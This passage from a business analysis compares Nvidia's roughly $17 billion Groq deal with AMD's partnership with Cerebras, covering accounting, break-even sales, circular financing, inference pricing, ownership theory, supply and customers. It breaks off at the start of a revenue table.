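Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. Under US accounting rules it arises only when a company buys a business, which means Nvidia's accountants treated the deal as an acquisition even though Nvidia bought no shares. Buyers also can't list a team of employees as a separate asset, so the value of Groq's engineers is part of the goodwill, which makes up 85% of the total. Nvidia valued the existing technology at only $2.5 billion, well under half of what investors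 had valued all of Groq at a few months earlier.

Nvidia has to write off the technology gradually against its profits, a process called amortisation. It doesn't give a separate schedule for Groq, but its planned amortisation for all intangible assets falls from $468 million in fiscal 2031 to $83 million in all later years combined. That drop would fit a five-year life for Groq's technology, with about $125 million written off per quarter. Goodwill stays on the books at full value unless Nvidia concludes that the business is worth less than it paid. If the LPX failed, Nvidia might have to write off some of the $14.4 billion in goodwill, which would reduce its profits but not use any more cash.

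*NVIDIA Through the Lens of Its Annual Report* (Jason, 2026), an analysis written with the help of AI, reports from the notes to the accounts that Nvidia took over none of Groq's customer contracts or existing products and that the goodwill is tax-deductible. Without those contracts and products, all of Nvidia's return has to come from what it builds and sells itself. US companies normally deduct such goodwill over 15 years, which at the federal rate of 21% would save Nvidia about $3.0 billion in total, or $200 million per year.

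### The gap between $17 billion and $20 billion

Neither TheEnergyMag nor Axios explains the missing $3 billion. It is most likely the Nvidia stock that replaced shares Groq's staff had not yet earned. When such stock is for work done after a deal, accounting rules exclude it from the purchase price, and the buyer records it as pay over several years.

Nvidia's accounts neither confirm nor rule this out, because they don't list stock-based pay for former Groq employees separately. In the six months to July, stock-based pay in research and development was $3.01 billion, $756 million more than a year earlier. If Nvidia had promised Groq's staff $3 billion over four years, that would account for $375 million of the increase, about half. But Nvidia's other hiring and higher share price could explain the whole increase.

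The payment schedule only partly supports a total of $20 billion. Axios reported a last instalment of about 5%, which would be $1.0 billion, almost exactly what Nvidia still owed in July. But the earlier payments would have been $17.0 billion and $2.0 billion, and Nvidia recorded $13.0 billion and $2.9 billion. It seems safest to treat $17 billion as the recorded price and $20 billion as a plausible total cost including staff.

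### How much more Nvidia has to sell

Either sum is small for Nvidia. Its revenue in the fiscal year of the deal was $215.9 billion, so $17 billion was about 29 days of sales. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion. At that rate, $17 billion was 13 days of sales or 24 days of profit. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in that quarter. For AMD, $17 billion would have been two quarters of data-centre revenue at its record level.

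A simple break-even calculation divides the cost by the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the product:

additional sales needed = amount to recover ÷ gross margin

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July, so it would need $22.7 billion of additional sales to recover $17 billion. It expects a margin of only 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), which would raise the sales needed slightly. The table also includes a case in which Nvidia wants a 10% annual return and makes the sales evenly over four years.

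| Amount to recover | Gross margin | Additional sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| $17 billion | 75% | $22.7 billion |
| $17 billion | 71% | $23.9 billion |
| $20 billion | 75% | $26.7 billion |
| $20 billion | 71% | $28.2 billion |
| $17 billion plus 10% per year | 75% | $28.6 billion |

The last case requires about $7.2 billion a year, or 1.5% of Nvidia's current annualized sales. A successful product could plausibly reach that level, but it would take a large number of racks. Nvidia hasn't published a price for the LPX, but if each rack sold for $2 million, the figure Jason mentions for an NVL72 rack, Nvidia would have to sell about 11,000 to recover $17 billion.

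The $22.7 billion has to come from additional sales. If customers spend $1 less on GPUs for every $2 they spend on LPX racks, Nvidia has to sell $45 billion of LPX racks to gain that much overall. But the LPX works together with Nvidia's GPUs, and a customer who wants very fast tokens might otherwise have bought a competing system. In that case, the GPU sales also count towards the break-even, and Nvidia could recover its money with far fewer LPX racks.

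Gross margin also leaves out the cost of designing and selling the next LPUs. Nvidia's operating expenses were about 8% of revenue in the October quarter. If the LPX business has the same ratio, the basic figure rises from $22.7 billion to about $25 billion. The ratio is probably higher at first for a new product line.

Outsiders may never learn whether the deal broke even, because Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue by type of customer. In the October quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else. LPX sales could reach several billion dollars without being visible in those numbers.

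### What AMD pays instead

AMD's direct costs are probably tiny by comparison. Its GPUs already existed, and Cerebras plans to install the racks in its own data centres, so AMD doesn't have to pay for the buildings or the power. AMD still needs engineers to adapt its software and test the connection. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million per year. At a 50% gross margin on the racks, AMD could recover that with $100 million of sales, about one day of its current data-centre revenue.

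AMD's larger cost is the revenue that goes to Cerebras. Suppose a customer spends $100 million on a fast-inference installation, half on GPUs and half on SRAM-based chips. Nvidia would receive the full $100 million, while AMD would receive $50 million for the GPUs and Cerebras would receive the rest. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the SRAM-based chips would yield $37.5 million in gross profit.

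By this measure, customers would have to spend about $45 billion on such installations before owning the second half was worth $17 billion. If they spent less, a company would do better to sell GPUs and leave the rest to a partner, provided the partnership won as many customers. Nvidia takes in $45 billion in about five weeks. AMD's data-centre business sells roughly $34 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, so a similar purchase would have been a much bigger risk for AMD.

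The revenue AMD gives up is also not very profitable currently. According to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), Cerebras had a gross margin of 20% in the third quarter of 2026, while analysts had expected about 36%. At that margin, the $50 million in the example would produce $10 million in gross profit instead of $37.5 million. The comparison is rough because Cerebras mostly sells computing as a service and pays for data centres, whereas Nvidia sells machines. Cerebras's margin may also improve as it grows, but AMD would have taken on the current low margin if it had bought the company.

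### What buying Cerebras would have cost

TechRadar's headline implies that AMD avoided a bill like Nvidia's. The price of Cerebras in July 2026 was in fact several times higher.

A buyer has to pay for all the shares, including those that employees and others can obtain through options and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) put Cerebras's fully diluted value, which counts those shares, at $35.7 billion for a share price of $120, implying about 297.5 million shares. TechRadar gives a price of around $227 in late June, four weeks before the partnership, so the company would have cost about $68 billion at the market price. Buyers of listed companies usually have to offer more than that, and a 30% premium would have raised the total to $88 billion.

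| Time in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| February, private funding round | – | $23 billion |
| May, public offering | $185 | $55 billion |
| Late June | $227 | $68 billion |
| Late November, before the Nvidia partnership | $100 | $30 billion |

The share count comes from early May, before Cerebras raised its offering price. Cerebras may have sold more shares than it first planned, which would make the true values higher. Option holders would also have to pay for their shares, which would make the values lower. Neither effect is likely to change the overall conclusion.

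AMD's $13.1 billion of cash and short-term investments would have covered less than a fifth of the June price, so AMD would have had to pay mostly with its own shares. The share price had more than doubled since January, which would have made this easier. But AMD's shareholders would have owned a company that the stock market valued at less than half as much five months later.

February would have been a much better time for AMD to buy Cerebras. Even with a 30% premium, the price would have been about $30 billion. AMD instead took a minority stake in its future partner through that month's funding round, as Cerebras (2026) confirms. The round raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion, so its investors together received about 4.3% of the company. Tiger Global led the round and at least eight others took part, so AMD probably contributed well under half of the money. Even several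 hundred million dollars would have been a small fraction of what Nvidia spent on Groq, and AMD could later sell the shares.

### Circular financing

Because AMD and Cerebras published no terms, circular financing could hide part of AMD's cost. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company, which then spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion of revenue and, at a 75% margin, $750 million of gross profit. Its net cash cost is only the $250 million it spent making the chips, and it now owns $1 billion of shares in the AI company. If the AI company succeeds, the chip maker does very well. If it fails, the chip maker loses the $250 million, the shares become worthless, and future orders disappear. Investors also can't tell how many chips the AI company would have bought with its own money.

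Such deals aren't always harmful. Suppliers have long given credit to customers, and a promising young company may have good uses for chips before it can afford them. The danger is greater when many companies depend on the same assumption, here that demand for AI will keep growing quickly.

Nvidia does far more of this than AMD in absolute terms. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports $17.5 billion of investments in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, including investments in AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products directly or through cloud companies. That total is slightly more than the recorded cost of the Groq deal. Nvidia also guaranteed $3.5 billion of lease and power obligations for young companies that build data centres.

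Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher total for the same year, but this probably overstates the problem. It counts $40.6 billion of marketable securities, and Nvidia's accounts show that it bought at least $14.1 billion of debt securities that year, mostly as a way of storing cash. Stronger evidence comes from the six months to July 2026, when Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. That equals almost a quarter of its revenue in the period, although not all of those companies are customers.

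AMD has mainly paid with its own shares. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI included a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At that price, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. Meta later received a similar warrant. In effect, AMD gives these customers a discount, and its other shareholders pay for it by owning a smaller part of the company.

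Offering customers shares is less risky for AMD than lending money, because they earn the shares only if they install the GPUs and the share price rises. It can still be very expensive if everything goes well. In the Anthropic deal that TechRadar mentions, AMD instead takes a stake in Anthropic, putting its own money at risk much as Nvidia does.

AMD's only known financial link with Cerebras is its February investment. Cerebras later became a buyer of AMD's racks, so the arrangement is circular, but probably only to a minor degree. AMD was one of many investors, it bought the shares almost six months before the partnership, and nothing suggests that Cerebras promised to spend the money on AMD hardware. The companies have not announced a warrant or a loan as part of the July agreement. AMD could support Cerebras more simply by discounting the racks, and outsiders would have no way to see it.

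Cerebras has a much larger arrangement of this kind with its own biggest customer. According to MicroVentures, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for about 33.4 million of its shares. At the late-June price, those shares were worth about $7.6 billion before subtracting whatever OpenAI has to pay for them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras deducted $36.4 million from its third-quarter revenue for customer warrants, leaving $210.8 million.

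OpenAI therefore has rights to shares in both AMD and Cerebras and is a large customer of both. AMD owns shares in Cerebras, which buys AMD's GPUs and may use them to serve OpenAI. A cut in OpenAI's spending would damage all of these relationships at once. AMD avoided Nvidia's $17 billion outlay but still depends on the same few AI companies.

### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the normal price for up to 2.5 times the speed, shows that some customers will pay a large premium for speed. Serving them doesn't necessarily require SRAM-based chips, because a provider can also generate each user's output faster on a GPU by putting fewer users in each batch, though it then has to charge each of them more.

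We can estimate how much more the provider has to charge per token from the earlier example of a single MI455X. In each pass, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights plus 1 GB of KV cache for each user. To earn the same revenue with fewer users, the provider has to raise the price per token by the same factor that total output falls.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Price per token needed for equal revenue |
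|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 162 | 20,700 | 1 times |
| 32 | 485 | 15,500 | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 971 | 7,770 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 15 times |

Tripling the speed from 162 to 485 tokens per second raises the price by only about a third, but the final step in the table, from 971 to 1,370, raises it more than fivefold. Delays between chips make real GPUs slower than the table shows, so their price starts to rise steeply at a lower speed. SRAM-based chips make the most sense at speeds where the GPU price rises steeply.

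Charging six times the price for 2.5 times the speed is therefore very attractive to anyone who owns GPUs. Nvidia and AMD can both meet that demand without Groq or Cerebras. The case for SRAM-based chips depends on customers who will pay a further premium to go from several hundred tokens per second to more than a thousand, and there is much less public evidence about those customers.

The value of an engineer's time gives some idea of what such customers might pay. Suppose a coding agent writes 20,000 tokens. This takes 400 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 160 seconds at 125, a saving of four minutes, or $6.67 for an engineer who costs $100 per hour. If the tokens normally cost $25 per million, a sixfold price adds $2.50, so the faster mode is worth buying. Going from 125 to 1,000 tokens per second is a larger speedup, but it saves only another 140 seconds, worth $3.89, because the first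 speedup already removed most of the wait.

This calculation leaves out the agent's input tokens, which can cost more than its output, and assumes that the engineer does nothing else while waiting. Cerebras says in its prospectus that software engineers are moving from writing code to "supervising fleets of AI coding agents" and gives this as a reason to want speed. The trend could also make speed less valuable, since someone who supervises ten agents can check one while the others work. Speed would still matter when the agents depend on each other's results or a company needs an urgent repair.

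Cerebras has a better argument, which is about answer quality. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often lead to a better answer. A model running at 1,000 tokens per second can generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning in ten seconds, while one running at 100 tokens per second would make the user wait 100 seconds for the same amount. Customers might pay for better answers within a fixed time, which could be worth much more than a few saved minutes.

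The prospectus also mentions voice assistants, which need to respond within a second to sound natural. Speech takes only about three or four tokens per second, so an ordinary GPU can easily keep up once the assistant starts talking. Very fast decode helps mainly if the assistant has to reason or look something up before it speaks.

### How large the demand is

Cerebras's sales are the most direct evidence of demand for fast inference, since speed is the main reason to choose its service. Cerebras reported that its cloud revenue grew 281% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.

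That is very fast growth from a low base. At the third-quarter rate, Cerebras would earn about $570 million a year from these services, while Nvidia needs roughly $7.2 billion a year in additional hardware sales in the 10% return case. For Nvidia to reach that figure, the market would have to grow many times over and Nvidia would have to win much of it.

However, current revenue probably understates demand, because Cerebras had too little data-centre space to serve all of its customers. Its contracted work of about $25 billion is close to the $22.7 billion that Nvidia needs, but only part of that spending goes to hardware, because cloud customers also pay for power, buildings and staff. MicroVentures values the OpenAI agreement alone at more than $20 billion. Since one company accounts for most of the known long-term demand, it is hard to tell how many others would pay for speed on a similar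 scale.

Cerebras cites Claude Code's reported revenue rate of $2.5 billion per year in February 2026 as evidence of a much larger market. The figure shows how much developers will pay for a good coding agent, but most of that revenue may have come from users at normal speeds. It gives some idea of how many people could be interested in fast tokens, but little indication of how many would pay extra for them.

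### Long prompts reduce the income from SRAM

Coding agents seem to be the most promising market for fast tokens, but they are also among the most expensive to serve, because they send very long prompts and each one takes up a large amount of SRAM.

The table shows the estimated effect on income for the roughly 20 wafers that Cerebras uses for Kimi K2.6. The weights leave about 380 GB for KV caches. The estimate assumes that every request receives 1,000 tokens per second, that the machines are full all year, and that the provider charges $10 per million output tokens and nothing for input.

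| Tokens in each request | KV cache per request | Requests at once | Income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 GB | 540 | $170 million |
| 32,000 | 2.2 GB | 169 | $53 million |
| 96,000 | 6.75 GB | 56 | $18 million |
| 250,000 | 17.6 GB | 21 | $7 million |

The price is an example, and no real service is full all year, but the ratios don't depend on either assumption. The same wafers earn about a tenth as much from 96,000-token requests as from 10,000-token requests. To make up the difference, a provider would have to charge ten times as much per output token or charge for the input. Moving prefill to AMD's GPUs doesn't solve this, because the wafers still have to hold the cache during decode. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number would double the number of requests the wafers can hold. Stacking DRAM on the wafer, as Cerebras plans for the CS-6, would help much more.

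Nvidia's split keeps the caches in HBM, which is far cheaper per gigabyte, but long prompts are still expensive to serve at high speed. The caches for fifty-six requests of 96,000 tokens take up 378 GB, which would require nine more wafers or fit on two Rubin GPUs. But two GPUs couldn't read them fast enough, because 1,000 passes per second would mean reading 378 TB every second. At the MI455X's 23.3 TB/s, which is similar to Rubin's bandwidth, that takes at least 17 GPUs. With speculative decoding at two tokens per pass, nine would be enough to generate tokens at the same speed.

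HBM's capacity advantage is therefore greatest at moderate speeds and shrinks as users demand faster answers. At 1,000 tokens per second, the cost comparison is between nine wafers and nine to 17 GPUs plus the LPUs that run the experts. A wafer system uses about 25 kilowatts and probably costs far more than a single GPU, so Nvidia's solution may well be cheaper for long prompts, but by much less than the difference in memory prices suggests.

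## Who controls the design, the supply and the customers

The Groq deal also gave Nvidia the right to decide what Groq's engineers build next. AMD has no such right over Cerebras's wafers, and Cerebras, not AMD, sells the joint service. How much this matters depends mainly on how closely the two kinds of chip have to fit together, because adapting a product to another company's chips is risky.

### When ownership is worth paying for

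An investment that is worth much less outside one relationship exposes the investor to what economists call the hold-up problem. If AMD paid for a custom chip to connect its GPUs directly to Cerebras's wafers, the chip would be of little use to anyone else. Cerebras could then demand better terms, and AMD would have little choice but to accept. AMD doesn't face this problem with a rack of its GPUs, since many buyers want it.

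Suppose the chip would cost AMD $60 million to develop and add $100 million to the profits of the joint service, for a combined net gain of $40 million. Suppose also that AMD could earn only $10 million from the chip with a different partner. Once AMD has spent the money, the two companies have $90 million to gain from staying together. If they split that evenly, AMD gets 10 + 45 = $55 million, which is less than it spent, so it would not develop the chip if it foresaw this. If the chip were worth $20 million elsewhere, AMD would get 20 + 40 = $60 million and break even.

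The companies could fix the split in a contract beforehand, but no contract written in 2026 can cover everything that might happen by 2029, such as a new type of model that needs a different connection. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* starts from this problem and defines ownership as the right to decide what happens to an asset whenever the contract doesn't say. The owner can't be held up as easily, so it invests more, while the other company loses those rights and invests less. In their theory, the company whose investment matters more should own the assets, but if both investments matter about equally, staying separate can be best.

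Groq still owns its original designs and has given Nvidia only a non-exclusive licence. But Nvidia employs most of the engineers and decides what goes into the next LPU, which gives it most of the control that matters in this theory. The deal also has the drawback that Grossman and Hart describe. Groq's engineers used to own shares whose value depended almost entirely on the LPU. Now they receive stock in a company that earns the recorded price of the deal in 24 days, so even a very successful LPU would hardly affect its value.

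AMD and Cerebras have less to fear from hold-up because most of their investments are useful elsewhere. AMD can sell its racks to other customers, and Cerebras's wafers can work with other companies' GPUs. But fear of hold-up may keep them from investing in a closer connection.

### Work in sequence and work that goes back and forth

In *When to Ally & When to Acquire*, Dyer, Kale and Singh (2004) recommend an alliance when one company finishes its task and hands the result to the other, preferably with one partner owning shares in the other. They recommend an acquisition when both companies have to keep adjusting to each other. Only 14% of the 200 US companies they surveyed had considered an alliance when they made their latest acquisition.

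Both deals appear to follow this advice. AMD's GPUs transfer the KV cache once per request, and AMD took part in Cerebras's funding round before the partnership. In Nvidia's system, data moves between GPUs and LPUs about 120 times per token, and Nvidia chose something close to an acquisition.

The match is a little weaker than it looks, because Dyer and colleagues are writing about organisations, not chips. A GPU exchanges data with its HBM billions of times per second, yet Nvidia and AMD both buy HBM from other companies. That works because an industry standard defines the connection, so engineers on each side can do most of their work separately. No such standard exists yet for splitting a model's layers between GPUs and LPUs, so Nvidia's engineers have to adjust both sides together, which makes ownership useful.

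Dyer and colleagues also consider four other factors. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Factor | Nvidia and Groq | Advice | AMD and Cerebras | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the work passes | Back and forth | Acquire | In sequence | Ally, with shares |
| Main resources | People and know-how | Ally, with shares | People and know-how | Ally, with shares |
| Duplicate resources to cut | Few | Ally | Few | Ally |
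| Uncertainty about the market | High | Ally, with shares | High | Ally, with shares |
| Competition for the partner | Unclear | Acquire if strong | Strong | Acquire |

A simple count favours an alliance in both cases. But Dyer and colleagues say companies that pass work back and forth should consider an acquisition even when the main resource is people, so Nvidia's choice is defensible.

They warn that people often leave after an acquisition. Intel paid $1.6 billion in 1999 for DSP Communications, which made chips for mobile phones. Intel then lost most of the key staff and the largest wireless customer, and by 2003 it had written off $600 million of goodwill. Nvidia's schedule for giving stock to Groq's engineers reduces this risk for a few years.

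AMD bought part of a funding round that sold only about 4% of Cerebras, which is probably too small a stake to give it the influence that Dyer and colleagues expect from owning shares in a partner. They favour a stake because it helps a company monitor its partner and affect what it does. According to Cerebras's prospectus, shares from before the public offering have 20 votes each and the new ones have one, which left the older holders with 99.2% of the votes. AMD's shares probably have 20 votes each, but so do those of the founders and much larger investors. The voting rules also mean that a rival couldn't gain control just by buying the publicly offered shares.

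Cerebras's work with its suppliers provides the clearest counterexamples to the advice. Xie and colleagues explain that a wafer has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras uses 900,000 because some are always defective. Each batch of wafers needs its own set of masks, the templates for printing the circuits, so that the upper wiring avoids the defects. Vicor makes custom power modules that feed 25 kilowatts into each wafer, and LiquidStack developed cooling units with Cerebras. Through this close, repeated work, separate companies have produced three generations of wafers.

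Hold-up is also a more realistic danger between Cerebras and its suppliers than between AMD and Cerebras. Xie and colleagues estimate that Vicor's parts cost nearly as much as the silicon wafer, which costs about $20,000, and Cerebras could not easily get them from anyone else. The suppliers presumably treat Cerebras fairly because they want the next order. A partnership that depends on future orders can work for a long time, but it becomes fragile if one side expects to stop buying.

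Dyer and his co-authors later became more cautious about alliances. In *The Relational View Revisited*, they argue that assets customised for a partner help create value, but that the same assets, and even trust, can reduce performance later. Partners may also start competing over the profits. AMD and Cerebras haven't published how they divide theirs, so they could have more to argue about if the service succeeds than if it disappoints.

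### Who decides what the next chips look like

Nvidia had no part in designing the LP30, so the two LPUs that follow will be the first to reflect its control over design. This table combines March 2026 information from Patel and colleagues and from ServeTheHome.

| | LP30 | LP35 | LP40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Manufacturer and process | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |
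| Main change | – | Nvidia's 4-bit number format | Nvidia's NVLink connections |
| Nvidia's part in the design | None | Minor update | Close joint design with its Feynman GPUs |

The LP35's new number format could halve the number of racks that some customers need, from about eight to four for Kimi K2.5. Nvidia developed the format for its own GPUs, and an independent Groq would have had much less reason to adopt it.

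The LP40 could bring a larger improvement, depending on how Nvidia uses NVLink. A direct NVLink connection between LPUs and GPUs would bypass the converter chip and Ethernet switch. But ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia might use NVLink only to connect the LPUs to each other, in which case the most important delay could remain.

Before Nvidia's ownership, Groq had already planned to move its fourth generation to TSMC, with the design company Alchip doing the physical layout. Nvidia can do that work itself. The plan also includes DRAM from SK Hynix stacked directly on the chip, which would ease the limited memory capacity common to all SRAM-based chips.

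Nothing announced so far gives AMD a say in the design of Cerebras's next wafer. Cerebras is planning the systems after the CS-3 itself. The CS-4 was approaching full production in November, and 24/7 Wall St. reports that Cerebras intends to preview the CS-5 in early summer 2027, with speeds of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user. AMD can make suggestions, like any partner, but Cerebras has good reason to keep its wafers compatible with several companies' chips instead of adapting them to AMD's.

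AMD has some influence as a supplier. All data entering or leaving a CS-3 passes through Xilinx chips, which AMD has made since buying Xilinx, and an AMD server stores extra KV caches for the wafer. When AMD and Cerebras systems are installed together, AMD therefore makes the parts at both ends of the connection. That should help its engineers speed up cache transfers, but it gives them no control over how much SRAM the wafer has or which number formats it supports.

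Nvidia may soon have more influence than AMD over how Cerebras's wafers connect to other chips. Cerebras is exploring NVLink Fusion with Nvidia, and if it adopts the technology, a future wafer could connect more easily to Nvidia's GPUs than to AMD's.

### What AMD could do without Cerebras

If Cerebras stopped working with AMD, AMD's simplest fallback would be to run decode on its own GPUs. By the earlier estimate, an MI455X could give each of eight users at most 971 tokens per second, and real systems are slower. That is enough for most customers, including many who pay for today's fast modes, but not for those who want well over 1,000 tokens per second.

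AMD could also look for another maker of SRAM-based chips, if its agreement with Cerebras allows that. A new partner would need a chip that works at large scale, and Groq's experience shows how hard that is. Groq's first chip dates from 2020, its second never reached customers, and its third came about six years after the first.

AMD's third option is to design such a chip itself. In June 2025, it reportedly hired the engineers of Untether AI, a Canadian startup that placed small processors beside blocks of SRAM. The idea resembles Groq's and Cerebras's, though Untether concentrated on saving energy. The hiring gave AMD people with relevant experience, but AMD hasn't announced a product from this team, and the engineers may well be working on its ordinary GPUs.

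AMD also knows how to add SRAM to existing designs. Since 2022 it has sold server processors with an extra layer of SRAM stacked on top, some with 768 MB of cache, more than an LP30. These caches are much slower than an LPU's memory because AMD designed them for a different purpose, but a GPU with a large stacked SRAM layer would be a natural product for AMD to try. New chips usually take about three years from first plans to volume production, so a project that started after the Groq deal would arrive around the end of 2028, the year of Nvidia's LP40.

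### Who can build enough machines

Nvidia has a supply advantage because Samsung makes the LP30 chip, which needs neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that connects HBM to a GPU. Patel and colleagues describe this as extra capacity that no competitor can use. Samsung had been short of customers for its best manufacturing processes, and it won Groq's business partly by offering good terms and investing in Groq.

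The LPX uses a lot of silicon for the memory it provides, but probably not enough to strain Samsung. A standard wafer fits about 60 chips of the LP30's size, so the 256 LPUs in one rack take up at least four wafers. Nvidia might have to sell about 11,000 racks to recover its $17 billion, according to the earlier estimate. That would require about 47,000 wafers if every chip worked, or 94,000 if half did. Over four years, this is 1,000 to 2,000 wafers a month, while large factories process tens of thousands.

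This advantage may not last. The LP40 will move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and advanced packaging, both of which Nvidia also needs for other products, and the stacked DRAM has to come from a memory maker. When capacity is short, Nvidia will then have to choose between LPUs and other chips, though it can make that choice itself because it owns both product lines.

Cerebras depends on TSMC, but uses its older 5-nanometre process. In August, Cerebras pointed out that it doesn't use HBM, 3-nanometre chips or TSMC's CoWoS packaging, all of which were scarce, and said it had secured the wafers it needed for continued growth. In its May prospectus, it had warned that the suppliers of nearly all its components and manufacturing services had not committed to any volume. The two statements are compatible if Cerebras reached an agreement with TSMC in between, but its suppliers of other parts may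 still have made no commitment.

Cerebras also expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new production lines at Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It had previously assembled the systems itself.

Data-centre space is a more serious limit. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, called it "a grand irony" that space was holding back such advanced technology, according to The Next Web. Cerebras had to rent back some of its own systems from a customer. Its finance chief expected this and the rapid expansion to lower the year's margins by 10 to 15 percentage points. By August, Cerebras had more than 600 MW of space in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and in November it had 700 MW.

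Large customers can usually provide buildings for Helios, AMD's half of the joint system, but Helios depends on the scarce components that Cerebras avoids. Each rack needs 864 stacks of the newest HBM, twelve for each of its 72 GPUs. The GPUs also need TSMC's most advanced processes and packaging.

SemiAnalysis predicted early in 2026 that manufacturing delays would push mass production of Helios into the second quarter of 2027, while AMD insisted it would ship the racks in the second half of 2026. AMD was at least partly right, since large customers were running the first racks by early November. But those few racks did not amount to mass production, and by early December it was unclear whether server makers had delivered many more.

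A shortage of Helios racks would not stop the joint service, because Cerebras can process prompts on older AMD GPUs or on Nvidia's. AMD has no substitute for Cerebras's wafers, so if Cerebras runs short of systems or buildings, AMD can't sell more GPUs for the service.

### Who has the customers

Cerebras runs the joint service, sets the prices that developers pay and sees how they use it. For now, AMD's customer is Cerebras, but AMD may deal with some customers directly once they can install both kinds of machine themselves.

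Nvidia sells LPX racks to cloud companies such as Nebius, which then run the service, so it doesn't sell tokens to developers either. Those companies can choose how many LPX racks to combine with their GPU racks, but they buy both from Nvidia, which can discount one to help sell the other. If demand for fast tokens grows, Nvidia earns more from each installation.

OpenAI is by far Cerebras's most important customer. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 MW of computing power that Cerebras would build in stages and host through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* later valued the deal at more than $20 billion and reported an option to expand to 2 GW by 2030. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, but waives the interest if Cerebras repays the loan by delivering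 computing capacity.

OpenAI's warrant for about 33.4 million shares has an exercise price of $0.00001 per share, so it would pay about $334 for all of them. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) explains when it can claim them:

- About a sixth became available in connection with the loan.
- Another 17% or so becomes available if Cerebras's market value averages at least $40 billion for a month.
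- The remaining two thirds depends on OpenAI buying the full 2 GW.

Cerebras has about 220 million shares outstanding, so a $40 billion valuation works out to $182 per share. The shares fell from $311 in mid-May to about $227 in late June, still above that price, so OpenAI has probably met the second condition, depending on how the contract measures the value. The third condition gives OpenAI a strong incentive to order more. At $100 per share, roughly the price in late November, those shares would be worth about $2.2 billion.

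The shares carry no votes, but OpenAI has influence over Cerebras as a customer. Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, and an OpenAI agreement worth more than $20 billion would make up about three quarters of that. Cerebras therefore has a strong reason to listen if OpenAI wants a wafer that suits its next model. AMD can't offer Cerebras a comparable amount of business.

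The contract also takes up most of Cerebras's data centre capacity. Cerebras had secured 700 MW for the end of 2027, less than the 750 MW it owes OpenAI through 2028. Some of this capacity could use AMD's GPUs for prefill, which would benefit AMD greatly, but neither company has announced such a plan. A joint service for other customers would have to compete with OpenAI for capacity. Cerebras is looking for more, and large cloud companies can install its machines in their own data centres.

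The contract may not be very profitable either. At 25 kW per wafer, 750 MW would power at most 30,000 CS-3 systems. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for each system cost $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. Parts for 30,000 systems would cost $13.5 billion, about two thirds of a $20 billion contract, before buildings, electricity and staff. The real number of systems should be lower, because other equipment also needs power and Cerebras will probably use many CS-4s, which draw more power. The estimate still helps explain why a company with so much contracted work is losing money.

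### Amazon, Microsoft and Cerebras's results

Amazon's Trainium 3 chips handle prefill in a multi-year partnership with Cerebras, the same job AMD's GPUs do, according to The Energy Mag. Amazon has more control over customers because it makes the prefill chips and also sells the service, while AMD only makes the chips. Cerebras expects the service to reach Amazon Bedrock, through which businesses use AI models in Amazon's cloud, in the first quarter of 2027. AMD's combination reached production first, in November.

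Oracle also plans to offer Cerebras's inference in its cloud in 2027. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) reports that Cerebras announced Microsoft as a customer on November 12, its third cloud giant after Amazon and Oracle. Feldman promised details in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports that he expected the first revenue in the first quarter of 2027.

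Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, notes that Cerebras's contracted work grew only slightly in the third quarter, which did little to settle concerns that its deals with companies other than OpenAI are small. This is weak evidence about the Microsoft deal. Feldman said the companies had signed it a month earlier, probably in October, in which case the total for the end of September would not include it. The concern is reasonable for the other deals. Contracted work rose by about $0.7 billion while Cerebras earned about $0.2 billion, which suggests about $0.9 billion of new contracts in three months.

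The table shows Cerebras's revenue under standard accounting rules. The figures come from the company, 24/7 Wall St. and Converge Digest, and the first-quarter hardware figure was calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Cloud and other services | Hardware | Total |
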